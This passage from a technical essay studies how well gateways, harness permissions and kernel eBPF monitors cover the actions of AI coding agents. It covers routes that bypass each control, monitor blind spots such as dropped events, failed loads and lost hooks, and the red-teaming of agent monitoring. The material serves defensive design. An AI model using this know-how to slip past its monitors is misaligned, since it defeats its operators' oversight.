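The basic gateway definitely covers one route, the fuller gateway three, harness permissions five and the kernel 13. Five routes escape every placement outside the kernel, so combining a gateway with harness permissions doesn't cover them. Toyoda and colleagues classified products largely from documentation, and most of those products use the placements with narrower coverage.

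Some of the table's entries are debatable. If the harness approves `python report.py`, the table lists the program as checked until the command returns, even though the harness never examines the files the script opens. The "no" for the harness's own file operations may be too strict, because the paper's example is Claude Code's file-editing tools, and Claude Code's permission modes do apply to edits.

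### Comparing a control's records with the kernel's

A control's own log can't reveal the actions that went around it. guardscope therefore compares the log with a second record, which an eBPF sensor called Tracee makes in the host's kernel:

1. Before the test, guardscope attempts an action that the policy must deny. The test starts only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal.
2. A real harness carries out a fixed list of actions. No model takes part, so every run is the same.
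3. guardscope matches the control's decisions to the kernel's events. It labels an action "checked" if the control made a decision about it, "bypassed" if the action took effect without one, and "prevented" if something outside the policy blocked it.
4. If the control reports a denial, guardscope confirms that the action left no trace in the kernel's record.

The list contains 15 actions, but they use only four of the 15 routes: remote tool servers, local tool servers reached through standard input and output, direct network connections, and operations by the harness itself. Seven of the actions are tool calls. The other eight write files, start processes, open direct connections or read credentials. The runs give these results for three placements:

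| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for all tool servers, with other connections blocked | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Kernel, using ActPlane | 7 | 0 | 8 |

All four tested routes are among the 13 that a kernel control could cover, so such a control could in principle have checked all 15 actions. ActPlane checked seven because it has hooks for only some kernel operations. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message sent with UDP, a protocol that doesn't set up a connection first. For the kernel, the runs support the conclusion that a control covers a route only if its developers have put a hook there. This is narrower than the claim by Toyoda and colleagues that the runs confirm their table.

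The gateway and the harness each checked the seven tool calls, while ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Harness permissions and ActPlane together should therefore cover 14 of the 15 actions, and a firewall would have blocked the remaining one, a UDP message. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test this combination, but their results are good evidence for it.

The researchers got the same counts on the two harnesses they compared and on two types of processor. They assessed the other 11 routes, including background processes and scheduled jobs, only by analysis. The tests also provide very little evidence about detection, because ActPlane denied just one action, by killing a new process. This shows that it can enforce a rule, but not how often it would make the right decision.

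### What each position can read

When an agent sends an email through a tool server, a gateway can read the recipient, subject and full text. The kernel handles the same email as encrypted bytes sent to a network address. A kernel monitor's records also include unrelated processes and don't identify the tool call behind each event. The kernel monitor covers nearly all the routes an agent can use, but it records much less about each one than a gateway does about the few it covers.

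In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) uses this difference to argue that a kernel monitor should be only a backstop. AARM is a proposed specification for systems that check agents' actions before they take effect. It separates actions that are always forbidden from those that are acceptable only in some contexts. Deleting database records, for example, is fine if the user asked the agent to clean up test data. A kernel monitor can block access to a forbidden file or address, but it doesn't have the user's request, so Errico concludes that it can't meet the specification by itself.

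ActPlane's labels track inside the kernel whether an agent sends data out after reading sensitive files, so Errico goes too far in claiming that the kernel can't detect this. Errico is right about intent, though, as the labels can't show whether the user wanted the data sent.

Errico notes that a gateway doesn't cover shell commands or local files, which are central to a coding agent's work. Monitoring code built into the harness has the most context, including the user's request and the model's reasoning, but it misses any action that doesn't pass through it. Once a generated script starts, the kernel monitor is therefore often the only control that applies to what the script does.

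### How a monitor fails without an attacker

Coverage can also fall while the monitor is running. An eBPF program usually puts its events in a buffer, and an ordinary program reads and analyses them. Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023) warns that the eBPF program can't make the monitored software wait. If the buffer fills, the software continues and the monitor loses events.

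Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 events and the analysing program reads 20,000 per second. A test suite that produces 60,000 per second fills the buffer in a quarter of a second:

- Growth: 60,000 − 20,000 = 40,000 events per second
- Time to fill: 10,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.25 seconds
- Events lost in the rest of that second: 40,000 × 0.75 = 30,000

The best remedy is to discard irrelevant events before they reach the buffer. *Hardening eBPF for runtime security*, by Fournier, describes Datadog's five years of work on an eBPF-based monitor. The monitor's filters drop up to 95% of events inside the kernel. In the example, a 95% reduction would leave 3,000 events per second, which the analysing program could easily handle. The monitor should also count lost events, because an incomplete trace can't establish that an agent didn't open a file. When Datadog's monitor detects that it has missed the start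 of a program, it gets the program's current details from `/proc`, where the kernel lists running processes.

A monitor that attaches after a command has started misses what the command has already done. `/proc` can show which processes are running, but not which files they have deleted. The harness should create the command's cgroup, attach and test the monitor, and only then start the command. Hooks can also disappear later, for instance when the kernel reloads one of its modules, so Datadog's monitor detects reloads and reattaches its hooks.

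Silence from a sensor may mean that nothing is happening or that the sensor has crashed. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a regular message confirming that the sensor is still running. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) recommend a report every 60 seconds and treat a machine as untrusted after two intervals without one. They number the reports so that nobody can pass off an old one as new. After a crash or restart, the machine has to prove its state from the beginning.

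Two minutes is too long for many agents. The agent that deleted 48,000 files on a Windows machine finished in less time. With reports every second, the supervisor would detect the missing reports after two seconds. But a heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running, not that the hooks work. A stronger check is to open a harmless test file at regular intervals and confirm that the event arrives.

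If a monitor's policy doesn't load and it starts with an empty one, it permits everything and reports no violations. guardscope catches this in its first step by attempting a forbidden action. Datadog's monitor refuses to start unless a minimum set of its eBPF programs has loaded. Loading failures are not rare. ActPlane's programs failed to load on two other kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

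A rule can also load correctly but never match anything, for example because it names a symbolic link while the monitor records the file that the link points to. Operators should test each rule with an action it is supposed to catch, and repeat the tests after every update.

Monitors on the same machine can also interfere with each other. In 2022, Datadog's monitor accidentally removed network filters belonging to Cilium, another eBPF-based tool, and cut off the programs that depended on them, although both tools worked correctly alone.

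### The 2023 warnings about eBPF

Trail of Bits gave six warnings about using eBPF for security. Fournier's account, written when Linux 6.18 was the latest kernel, indicates that four of them still hold:

| Warning in 2023 | Later position | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel sometimes fails to run a probe | Still holds, especially for probes on function returns under heavy load | Use few return probes and allow more to run at once |
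| An eBPF program's 512-byte stack is too small for long file paths | Developers can work around it | Store the path elsewhere in kernel memory |
| A program can have only 4,096 instructions | Out of date: the limit rose to 1 million in Linux 5.2 | None needed on newer kernels |
| Data can change between the check and its use | Still holds | Read the kernel's own copy |
| Too many events overwhelm the monitor | Still holds | Filter in the kernel and count losses |
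| A probe can't read memory that the kernel has moved to disk | Still holds, and the read fails silently | Read the kernel's own copy |

Linux 5.2 came out in 2019, so the warning about instructions was already out of date for newer kernels when Trail of Bits published it. Kernel changes also create new gaps. Linux 5.6 added another system call for opening files, and a monitor that hooked only the older ones would have missed files opened with it. Developers have to keep updating the list of hooks.

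### Protecting the sensor itself

A monitor may keep reporting after someone has altered it. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that operators should treat the software that records agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as it stood on July 21. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR, which published the findings, has not evaluated the patches.

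One protection is to check eBPF programs before the kernel runs them. *Hornet*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a security module that verifies a program's digital signature, which shows whether anyone has changed the program since its developer signed it. Hornet only reports the result, so another module has to reject unsigned programs. It also doesn't protect a program from changes after it has loaded.

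The framework by Spina and colleagues deals with that later period. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, developed it with two companies and released it for public review in July 2026. It applies to programs in hardware-protected memory and calls for repeated checks of the hardware, the installed software and the running system. Checks of the running system include comparing the kernel's table of system calls with a known good copy.

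Fuhriman (2026), in *MITRE's New Framework*, presents the framework as a way to secure eBPF itself, but it mostly uses eBPF as a source of evidence about other programs. Fuhriman works for one of the two companies, Invary, which sells software for checking running kernels. The framework includes a warning that comparing fixed kernel tables can miss hooks added while the system is running, and it requires operators who don't check for such hooks to disclose that gap. Fuhriman is still right that checks at loading time aren't enough.

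The framework's protections also remain largely untested. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) leaves testing against a working implementation to future work. It acknowledges that cryptography can't force a compromised reporter to send unfavourable reports, which is why the framework relies on heartbeats.

### Failing open or closed

A control fails open if actions continue when it stops working, and fails closed if they stop. Errico's specification requires gateways to fail closed, so tool calls fail when a gateway is down. For monitoring code inside the harness, it recommends failing closed but allows either choice. If a vendor hosts a company's agent, the specification requires the vendor to let the company deny any action when the company's policy service doesn't respond in time.

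An eBPF monitor that only records events fails open by default. It can fail closed only if a supervisor outside the sandbox acts when the monitor's heartbeat stops. The supervisor can freeze the agent's cgroup and hold outgoing requests, then resume the work once the monitor has restarted and passed its tests. Some network connections may time out during the freeze, and freezing can't undo anything that happened before the supervisor noticed the missing heartbeat.

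Failing closed can turn a fault in the monitor into an outage. If an operator installs a faulty update on every machine at once, every agent stops. Fournier recommends releasing updates gradually, which limits the damage to the first few machines.

Whether an agent should keep running after its monitor stops depends on what the agent can reach. An agent with production credentials should stop too. An agent running tests in a disposable sandbox, without credentials or network access, may do little harm by continuing, provided that the harness marks the trace as incomplete and holds the results until someone has checked them.
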